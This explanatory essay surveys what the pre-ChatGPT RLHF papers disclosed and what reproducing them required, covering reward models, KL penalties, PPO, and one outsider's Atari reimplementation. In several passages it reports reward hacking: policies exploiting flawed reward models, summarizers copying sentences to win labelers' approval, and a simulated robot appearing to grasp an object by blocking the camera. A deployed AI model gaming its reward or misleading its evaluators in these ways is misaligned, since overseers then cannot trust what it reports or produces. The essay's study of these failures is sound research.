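# What the preference-learning papers before ChatGPT disclosed about reproducing RLHF

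## What RLHF is and what a copy of it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine-learning model on tasks where people can recognize a good output but can't write a formula for one. Labelers, usually paid contractors, compare two or more outputs and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first tried this on simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to large language models in 2019.

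The method became famous through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. As Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, by the same methods as its earlier model InstructGPT apart from slight differences in data collection. OpenAI had published a paper on InstructGPT that March. In some sense, then, the recipe was already public. Whether anyone outside could have followed it depends on what came with the papers, and these are the main ones:

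- June 2017: Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI and DeepMind)
- September 2019: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI)
- September 2020: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (OpenAI)
- December 2021: Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT* (OpenAI)
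- December 2021: Askell, Bai and colleagues, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic)
- March 2022: Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper (OpenAI)
- April 2022: Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic)

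RLHF is now one part of a longer series of tuning steps. When ChatGPT came out it was the central one.

### The three stages

RLHF starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model contains a lot of knowledge, but it tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Lambert prompted one, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had been through RLHF and other tuning, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

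Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. Labelers write example answers, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts, and the developers train the base model further on them, still by predicting the next word. The resulting model answers prompts, but its training included no information about which of two plausible answers people would prefer.

The reward model supplies that. The tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, and a labeler says which is best. Ziegler and colleagues had begun by asking for ratings from 1 to 10 instead, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons avoid both problems. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Write r(x, y) for its score of answer y to prompt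 x. For each comparison, training tries to lower this loss:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the σ term is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the σ term is about 0.18 and the loss is about 1.70. The gradient on the scores is also about four and a half times as large for the wrongly ordered pair, so training concentrates on mistakes.

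The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and someone has to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. They also had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

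In the reinforcement learning stage, the model, now called the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring without a human is attractive but risky, because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, and only for the kind of text it was trained on. A policy trained hard enough against any such score will produce text that scores well but that nobody wants. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a policy trained without restraint toward an automatic measure of positive sentiment. One continuation of a passage of fiction included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

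The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which replaces the plain score with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a sensible answer that scores 1.5 and whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.10. The ratio is 5 and its logarithm 1.61, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16 and the answer keeps 1.34. Now take a piece of gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores at 3.0. The starting model would have produced it once in a trillion tries, and the policy produces it half the time. The logarithm is 26.9, the penalty is 2.69, and only 0.31 remains, so the sensible answer wins. Lower β to 0.03 and the gibberish wins, by 2.19 to 1.45. Both values are real ones: Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news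 articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm in this formula equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under this penalty, the ideal policy π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If the starting model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer answer scores one point higher, the ideal policy gives the rarer answer 23% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. The method therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and it can improve very little if good answers are not among them.

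Most of these papers use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the policy. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each point in an answer. PPO raises the probability of words that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It makes a few passes over the batch, then discards it and samples a new one.

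Several passes over the same data can change a policy far too much. As Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, PPO therefore clips the gain. With their suggested setting of 0.2, if a word had probability 0.10 when the policy produced it, raising that probability above 0.12 in the same round brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any restraint averaged −0.39, worse than random. Clipping limits the change in each round, but many small changes can add up, so RLHF normally also uses the KL penalty, which limits the total distance from the starting policy.

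### What a copy needs

A working copy of RLHF needs nine things: a base model, prompts, demonstrations, comparisons, instructions for the labelers, training code, hyperparameters (settings the developers choose, such as β or the learning rate), computing power, and a way to evaluate the result. Missing any one of them can prevent a copy, though some are much easier to replace than others.

The base model is the hardest requirement to meet. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train GPT-3, the base of InstructGPT. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues put supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning at 60, together less than 2% of the compute for GPT-3. A team without a comparable base model therefore still needed nearly all of the compute. Good tuning also doesn't make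 up for a weak base. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a from-scratch rewrite of OpenAI's 2020 summarization system, and reports that most words in the tuned models' summaries were ones the base model would have picked anyway.

Even someone who gets a base model free may lack the computing power for RLHF. PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory at once (the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value model) and must generate new text throughout training. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 processors each to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3.

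Prompts are trivial to collect for a narrow task, but for a general assistant they have to resemble what users will ask. OpenAI had users to supply them. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier InstructGPT models, and about 57% of those prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. These figures overstate the value of the prompts, because InstructGPT was also trained on comparisons and the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. The models fine-tuned on public collections did only slightly worse than the version of InstructGPT that had supervised fine-tuning alone.

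Without demonstrations, labelers may have to compare outputs that don't answer the prompt. Lambert holds that most of the later steps require a model with some basic ability to follow instructions. That is probably right for an assistant but too strong as a general rule, because Ziegler and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for summarization directly on a base model and got usable, if odd, summaries.

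Comparisons are expensive to collect, and they become less useful as the policy changes. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the policy's output moves away from that text as the policy improves. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons during training, which they needed for their best summaries but not for simpler stylistic tasks. Anyone who downloads another team's comparisons gets judgments about text from that team's model.

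A reproduction also needs the instructions given to the labelers. For the 2019 summaries, the instructions asked labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. The same code with different instructions would have produced a different model. Written instructions are not enough, either. Ouyang and colleagues also screened their roughly 40 labelers with a test and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and the labelers still agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

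Code matters because written descriptions leave out details. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, calls written language a poor replacement for code. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 implementation details that affected their copy of RLHF. For example, the 2020 paper omits a square root that the code includes in the formula for the reward model's initial weights. Small mistakes can have large effects. During the 2019 work, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labelers to rank sexually explicit text lowest, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues didn't notice until the run had finished because they were asleep.

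Missing hyperparameters are less of an obstacle for those with the resources to search for them. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for each stage of its summarization system, but Huang and colleagues got by with a single rate for all stages. Even good settings do not guarantee a good run, though. Huang and colleagues trained each model size from four random starting points, and two of the smallest models ran words together without spaces. Both reached higher penalized rewards than the other models of that size, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

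Someone reproducing RLHF who tracked only the reward would have kept those two models. Human judgments can also mislead. In 2019, labelers preferred the sentence-copying model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a sign that the labelers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. The problem is worse for a general assistant, because the main test of InstructGPT relied on OpenAI's labelers and on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and outsiders had access to neither.

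### Rerun, reimplementation, rebuild

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for copying a result. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) notes that authors use the same terms for distinct concepts. Gundersen sorts attempts by what the original team shared: text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. For RLHF, it is more useful to ask what the second team reuses, because much of the cost lies in things that the original team can describe in a paper without sharing.

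A rerun executes the original code on the original data. It needs nearly everything used in the original work, including the base model's weights, and success shows that the published materials produce the published numbers. Gundersen sees little value in rerunning a program on identical hardware, since the only difference is who runs it. That seems too harsh for RLHF, where two runs with the same settings can diverge widely.

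A reimplementation is new code, checked against the published results. It needs the data and a clear result to match, but not the original code, and it tests whether the published description was complete.

A rebuild makes a system of the same kind with one's own base model, data and labelers. The copyist has to supply every expensive ingredient, so this is the most demanding kind of reproduction to carry out, though it needs the least from the original paper, perhaps only a good description. Success depends on whether people like the result, since there is no exact number to match. This is the kind of reproduction that matters to a competitor, because a perfect rerun of InstructGPT would have produced a model that OpenAI already had.

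A release can allow one kind of reproduction but not another. With the comparisons but no code, others can reimplement the method but can't rerun it. With the code and comparisons but no base model, they still can't rerun it exactly, though a company with a strong model of its own might be able to rebuild from them. Anyone with a few processors can rerun a complete release for a small model, but that doesn't show whether the same settings work at a hundred times the size.

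## Deep RL from human preferences in 2017 and its first outside reproduction

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied RLHF to eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agents began with random behavior, so reproducing the work doesn't require a base model, prompts or demonstrations, three of the nine things needed to reproduce RLHF. The tasks also have built-in scores, which the agents never saw but outsiders can use to check a reproduction. This should make the paper the easiest in the series to reproduce, but one outsider needed about eight months to do it as a side project.

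Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, the agent, by trial and error. It normally relies on a reward function, a formula that a programmer writes to score each of the agent's actions. A person can't score every action instead, because the agent may need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior and trained a reward model to score the rest.

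Researchers had learned rewards from preferences before, but on much smaller problems. NIPS 2017 published three reviews with the paper, and two of the reviewers saw it as a minor extension of that earlier work. Most of the parts were already in print, which made the paper easier to reproduce.

### How the 2017 method worked

Three processes run asynchronously. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward. Software cuts the agent's behavior into clips of one to two seconds and shows them in pairs to a labeler, who picks the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". The reward model trains on the labeler's answers. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs the labeler couldn't judge.

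A reward model for text gives one score to a whole answer. This one gives a reward r to every time step, and the score of a clip is the sum of its rewards:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(sum of r over clip 1 − sum of r over clip 2)

From there the loss is the same as for text. A labeler who prefers a clip doesn't point to the moment that was good, so the model has to learn that from many judgments. Comparing single frames would remove this problem, but when Christiano and colleagues tried it on the robot tasks, the agents did much worse for the same number of comparisons. Labelers also needed a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip, so the researchers settled on the shortest clips for which this no longer dominated the time spent judging.

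"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, but it gives no formula for this. The natural one is P′ = 0.9P + 0.05, since a random answer picks each clip half the time. The adjustment matters when a labeler presses the wrong key. Suppose the reward model scores two clips 10 points apart and the labeler picks the lower one. Without the adjustment, the loss is 10.0, and training pulls the scores toward the mistake at full strength. With it, the loss is about 3.0, close to its maximum, and the pull is less than a thousandth as strong.

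Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one. Each learned from a different random resample of the comparisons, with about 37% held back to check for overfitting, and the agent received the average of the three predictions. The models were also used to choose which pairs the labeler saw. The software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeler's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. This was meant to avoid spending a person's time on pairs with a predictable answer, but on some tasks the agents did better when the software picked pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule a crude approximation.

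The researchers trained the agents with existing algorithms. The Atari agents learned by advantage actor-critic (A2C), which runs 16 copies of the game in parallel and uses a value model, as PPO does. The robots learned by trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO. The researchers kept settings that had worked on ordinary tasks, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied behavior. They changed it because an agent that settles into a routine too early won't explore when the predicted reward changes.

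The method has no KL penalty, because the agent starts out acting randomly and there is no reason to keep it close to that behavior. The main protection against a wrong reward model is to keep asking people to compare clips of the agent's current behavior. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent. The rest came at a decreasing rate, which fell to half its initial level after 2 million frames. Christiano and colleagues add in the conference version that the software drew its candidate clips from the agent's latest behavior.

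### What the agents learned

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, on all eight tasks. To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also had a program answer the queries using the true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, depending on the task. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions were to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

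With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. This is surprising because the comparisons contained no information beyond that reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward is smoother because it also rewards behavior that usually comes just before a success. One NIPS reviewer found this unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added two other possible explanations, the scale of the rewards and the entropy bonus. If either is right, the result depends partly on the training settings, and a reproduction with slightly different settings might not show it.

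The Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each game. On most games, these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but did not match it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human comparisons, the Qbert agent couldn't finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm, which had little to learn from because random play almost never overtakes a car. Labelers rewarded any progress toward overtaking. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback*, where they wrote that the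 method failed to work at all on games like Qbert and Breakout.

The best-known result, which has no score, is a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper that learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. It learned from 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour, during which it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip. The post includes that function, so anyone can rerun the training with the handwritten reward. The training from human feedback is harder to check, because the researchers made the 900 judgments themselves and the evidence is a video.

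When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents often learned bizarre behavior. A Pong agent, for example, learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Leike and colleagues describe the same failure when feedback stopped early. The cause is that the agent's behavior drifts away from what the early comparisons covered, and the same problem later led Ziegler and colleagues to keep collecting comparisons for text.

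New comparisons don't help if the labeler can't see what is happening. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, because it held its hand between the object and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to help people judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of compute, for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. The labels cost about $36, for 5 hours of work at the US minimum wage. Neither figure includes failed runs or the researchers' time, but any university lab could afford to try reproducing this work, which wasn't true of the later papers that used large language models.

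### What the paper and RL-Teacher disclosed

The paper's Appendix A gives most of what a programmer would need for the Atari system. It lists the reward model's layers and the agent's learning rate, 0.0007, which falls toward zero on a schedule of 80 million time steps, though the runs stopped at 50 million. It also reports that 500 of the comparisons were collected before training and that the reward model trained for 200 passes over these. After that, the model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new judgments would have enough influence.

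The appendix also lists changes to the tasks that someone reproducing the work would be unlikely to guess. Atari games show the score on the screen, and a reward model could learn to read it, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black box. They hid the speedometer in Enduro for the same reason. The standard robot tasks restart when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from the restarts alone that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues replaced the restarts with a penalty in the task's true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. A reproduction that left out these changes might get better scores than the paper because its agents had learned partly from this extra information.

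The appendix, however, gives no learning rate or optimizer for the reward model, the one component that was new to most readers. It also gives no formula for the 10% error. The agent's settings seem to contain a mistake as well. They list the Adam optimizer with "α = 0.99", but α usually denotes Adam's learning rate, which the appendix gives as 0.0007. The 0.99 probably belongs to another optimizer, RMSProp.

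The paper is unusually open about its labelers. Appendix B prints their instructions, including the keyboard shortcuts and whom to message when the server ran out of clips. The main instruction is to "select the one in which better things happen", followed by a line or two on each task. For Hopper, the first priority is for the robot's center to move right, and height breaks ties. Atari labelers first had to play the game themselves for five minutes. The appendix has no instructions for the backflip, presumably because the researchers judged it themselves.

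The human results are also hard to use as a target. Each human-feedback curve in the paper shows a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. On two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of the contractors, and the Hopper curve is irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. An outsider who got a lower curve couldn't have known whether the cause was a bug or chance.

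OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* (3 August 2017), posted two months after the paper, announced RL-Teacher, an open-source package with a reward model, example agents and a web app in which people compare clips. Without the agents, the package was less than 1,000 lines of Python. The documentation in the *rl-teacher* repository starts with a run on the true reward, to check that the agent can learn at all. The next run uses synthetic comparisons, and after that a person judges the clips. This is a good order for finding bugs, because each run adds one thing that can go wrong.

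RL-Teacher, the official release, implements the paper's system only for the robot tasks, although its documentation describes it as the full system. It included neither the altered Atari games nor a reward model for images. Atari support is in a separate project by Max Harms, who had written much of RL-Teacher. The robot code probably didn't produce the published curves, because its TRPO came from an open-source version by Kevin Frans that Harms had integrated and tuned. Users also needed a license for MuJoCo, the physics simulator.

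OpenAI didn't release the contractors' comparisons either, so outsiders could reimplement the work but not rerun it. This mattered little for training a new agent, because a program can produce synthetic comparisons for free. It mattered more for checking the paper, because the original answers would have let anyone measure how often labelers contradicted the true score and judge whether 10% was a reasonable guess.

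### Rahtz's reimplementation

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes trying to rebuild the Atari system to improve his machine-learning skills. He expected it to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Life outside the project caused some of the delay, but getting the system to work on even a supposedly simple test task took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

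That task was to move a dot to the middle of a square, with synthetic comparisons. He then tried Pong, also with synthetic comparisons, and the paper's Enduro experiment, in which a person teaches the agent to stay level with other cars. He succeeded at all three, though for Enduro he added a time limit so that the weather in the game wouldn't change. The paper's own agent had trouble when the background changed. He didn't attempt the robots or the other five games, so his work confirms that the method can be made to work from the description but provides little evidence about most of the published curves.

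Rahtz lost a couple of months to his worst bug. The agent and the reward model both receive images of the game, and he had forgotten to normalize the images (put their values on a standard scale) when he trained the reward model. Training failed, but the reward model predicted the comparisons as accurately as it should, so he looked elsewhere. Training went much better when he tried feeding in the difference between successive frames. He was tempted to keep this as an improvement, but then asked himself why it made such a difference on so simple a task. He realized that subtracting one frame from the next removes the background, which suggested that the scaling was the problem.

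A second problem, which was never explained, involved dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. His code switched off different parts for the two clips in a pair, so the network processed them differently. He thought this was a mistake, but when he switched off the same parts for both clips, training stopped working completely. The reward model's accuracy again looked exactly the same. Accuracy on comparisons is the obvious thing to monitor in a reward model, but in both cases it did not show whether the system worked.

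Near the end, Rahtz's dot task stopped working, so he repeated an earlier successful run three times with the same settings. One of the three worked. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but if the true success rate is one in three, a single test of a correct program fails two times out of three, and three tests all fail about 30% of the time. He had been judging changes to his code by single runs. Testing properly meant repeating each run with different random seeds, and one Pong run already took about 10 hours on 16 processor cores.

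He spent about $850 on compute, in addition to free use of his university's cluster. That is 34 times the $25 in the paper, which accurately reports the price of one run once everything works. The paper omits the total that the researchers spent before their first good run, which would have been more useful to someone budgeting for a reproduction.

Rahtz apparently didn't use RL-Teacher. He never mentions it in his account, although it was available for most or all of the project. He took the A2C agent from Baselines, OpenAI's collection of standard algorithms, and wrote the reward model and the labeling interface himself. Even without Atari support, RL-Teacher would have saved him some trouble, because he could have compared his reward model with a working one and used simple tasks with known learning curves instead of one he had designed himself. He later warned others that it is easy to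 make mistakes when designing your own "easy" tasks.

The paper could have prevented some of Rahtz's difficulties, but probably not the longest one. Christiano and colleagues tell readers to normalize the predicted rewards but say nothing about scaling the images. Rahtz describes his error as forgetting, so a sentence about scaling might not have helped. Working Atari code would have helped, because he could have run it alongside his own until the two diverged. But a single sentence would have settled whether the original used the same dropout for both clips in a pair. Another would have settled how to add the 10% error, which Rahtz left out because he couldn't see how to make it affect training, though the simple mixture above does.

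Christiano and colleagues could also have warned him about failed runs. Their curves for synthetic comparisons are averages, and they don't report how many runs failed. With that count, a reader would have known from the start to run everything several times. But they couldn't have told him which settings suited a task he had made up, and no disclosure would have revealed the multithreading bug he overlooked for several months.

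He also learned that the method could work on Pong and Enduro without several of its parts, which rerunning the original code wouldn't have shown. Besides the 10% error, he left out the ensemble, the choice of pairs by disagreement, the falling rate of questions and one of the paper's safeguards against overfitting. Those parts may still matter on harder tasks, and the paper's own tests suggest that some do, but someone trying to reproduce the method quickly could have started without them.

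*learning-from-human-preferences*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, is his code after a substantial cleanup in spring 2020, mostly by Cody Wild, to make it easier to use in research. Open implementations are now easy to find. The imitation library, documented in *Preference Comparisons*, includes the 2017 algorithm with the ensemble as an option, and *DIY RLHF* comes with code for the whole process on Atari, which OpenAI's release had left out.

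## GPT-2 trained on human preferences in 2019, with training code released

In September 2019 OpenAI published its first results from applying RLHF to a large language model. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from web pages. Unlike the agents of 2017, which started from random behavior, GPT-2 could write fluent English before any labeler saw its output. The model was given four tasks. In two, it continued a passage from a book, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical detail in the other. In the other two, it summarized text, using Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in one and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset in the other.

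OpenAI released training code with the paper, along with some of the labels and a few small trained models. The work is still harder to check than the Atari experiments because a summary has no built-in score. Anyone who reproduced the system would have needed labelers to judge its summaries.

### Four outputs at a time

Labelers saw four outputs for the same prompt and picked the best. Reading a news article takes a while, and someone who has read it can judge four summaries for little more effort than two. The reward model's loss is

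−log(e^(score of the chosen output) / sum of e^(score) over all four outputs)

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. Suppose the four outputs score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. If the labeler picks the first, the probability is 0.58 and the loss is 0.55, compared with 0.08 and 2.55 if the labeler picks the last. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to the loss for pairs. A pick shows that the labeler preferred one output to the other three, but not how those three compare.

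The reward model and the policy both began as copies of GPT-2. The researchers tried several times to save computation by combining them into a single network, but couldn't get it to work. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes (a prompt and the policy's answer) for the policy, so the shared network either learned too little of the reward task or overfitted to it. This negative result is useful to anyone reproducing the work, who might otherwise try the same thing.

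The KL penalty also helped define the style tasks. Labelers judged only how cheerful or how vivid a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### One step of the controller

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted quite different distances from the starting model. Such runs are hard to compare, because a policy that drifts further can earn more reward while producing less natural text. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance in advance and varied β to reach it.

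They aimed for a KL divergence of 6 nats for vivid text and 10 for cheerful text. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) At 6 nats, a typical continuation is about 400 times as probable under the tuned model as under the starting model. The continuations were 24 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so that is a factor of only about 1.3 per token.

A controller adjusts β as training proceeds:

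error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose β is 0.15, the target is 6 nats and the latest batch measures 9. The raw error is 0.5, the cutoff reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2% to 0.153. The slightly stronger penalty pulls the policy back toward the original model. A measurement of 3 nats would lower β to 0.147. One unusual batch can therefore change β by at most 2%, but 35 increases of that size are enough to double it, and a run has about 1,950 batches.

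The summarization runs used a fixed β. Current recipes mostly use a small constant β or no KL penalty at all. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his RLHF course that TRL, Hugging Face's training library, once included a controller that adjusted β during training, but its developers deleted it in a rewrite.

### Style needed 5,000 comparisons

Labelers preferred continuations from the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to those from the untuned model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. Each figure covers 1,024 passages, with three labelers voting on each. Tuning on 20,000 comparisons instead made almost no difference.

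The researchers also trained a model to score well on a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human comparisons 77% of the time. This is good evidence for the method's main premise, that a reward learned from people can work better than a ready-made one.

In a separate test, the classifier answered the comparisons in place of the labelers. The policy then needed 20,000 to 60,000 answers to score nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier. This is consistent with the figure of 5,000, because getting close to the highest score that training can reach takes more data than producing text that labelers prefer to untuned GPT-2's.

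The samples in the paper suggest that labelers preferred the cheerful model because its characters often smile. Seven of the nine cheerful continuations printed in the appendix mention a smile, while none of the nine from untuned GPT-2 do. For example, after a passage in which three people approach a constable at a police station, one of the tuned model's continuations includes "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling". This style might become repetitive over a whole novel, and a lower KL target might have reduced the repetition.

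### Why the summarizers copied

The policy trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries copied most of its sentences, but it did so selectively, for example by usually skipping greetings at the start of Reddit posts. The figures in this table come from OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). For the accuracy columns, the researchers themselves read 30 summaries from each model and dataset.

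| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| RLHF | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |

The results in the table explain much of the copying. GPT-2 paraphrased badly, swapping names or joining unrelated facts, and its summaries were usually false, but any sentence it happened to copy was true. Since the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, a careful labeler would often have picked the copy, and training would have made copying more common.

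Careful labeling doesn't explain everything. Labelers also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, both for news (84% of the time) and for Reddit. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They think labelers wanted to work fast and followed a simple rule, which OpenAI words as "if the summary copies, then select it."

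This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the results and didn't observe anyone working this way. The Reddit result is easier to justify than the news result, because some of the Reddit summaries were bad enough that they should have lost. The people who posted on Reddit wrote them, and the paper prints one in full: "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

Labelers preferred pure copying to the output of the model trained on 60,000 comparisons. A baseline that repeated the first three sentences of the source beat the model 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

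The best model depended on the measure. ROUGE, an automatic score, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On both datasets, supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF gave the highest average ROUGE score of any model the researchers trained, and RLHF alone scored lower than supervised fine-tuning alone. But labelers preferred RLHF alone to the combination 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. Someone reproducing this work would have had to choose whether to aim for high ROUGE scores or for labelers' approval, and the researchers themselves didn't trust the approval result, which they had trained the model to achieve.

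### Collecting labels while the model trains

For the main summarization runs, labelers worked while the policy was training, so they always judged recent output. Ziegler and colleagues call this online collection. In offline collection, labelers judge only the original model's outputs, and the reward model doesn't change once policy training starts.

The online system followed a schedule. If N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N the final number, the system should have

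N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels before episode n. Halfway through, that is 75% of the labels still to come after N₀. If labelers fell behind, training paused. The system retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from GPT-2 and using every label so far.

The system was difficult to run because a bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy stopped all three, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. Labels also typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time the contractor identified a bad labeler, some of their answers might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers partly blame this for their failure to catch the preference for copying.

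The benefit of online data collection is less certain than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, labelers preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to the offline model's 71% of the time, but the results table lists 64%, and 65% for news. In the same table, labelers preferred the Reddit model trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000 labels 60% of the time. More data shouldn't make a model worse, so that result is probably chance variation between training runs, and it is nearly as large as the supposed benefit of online collection. Online collection also improved ROUGE scores on news by about 3 points, but the researchers warn in a footnote that this could be mostly noise.

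They planned to work in batches, collecting many labels, training the reward model, training the policy against it, and then collecting labels on the new policy's output. Labelers can then take days to answer, and a researcher can test each part separately. The OpenAI team switched to batches for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and also supervised labelers much more closely. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and fully online training on math problems and instruction following in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, and both did much better than offline training. These experiments tested how to train a policy, not when to collect labels from people, so they support the 2019 plan only indirectly.

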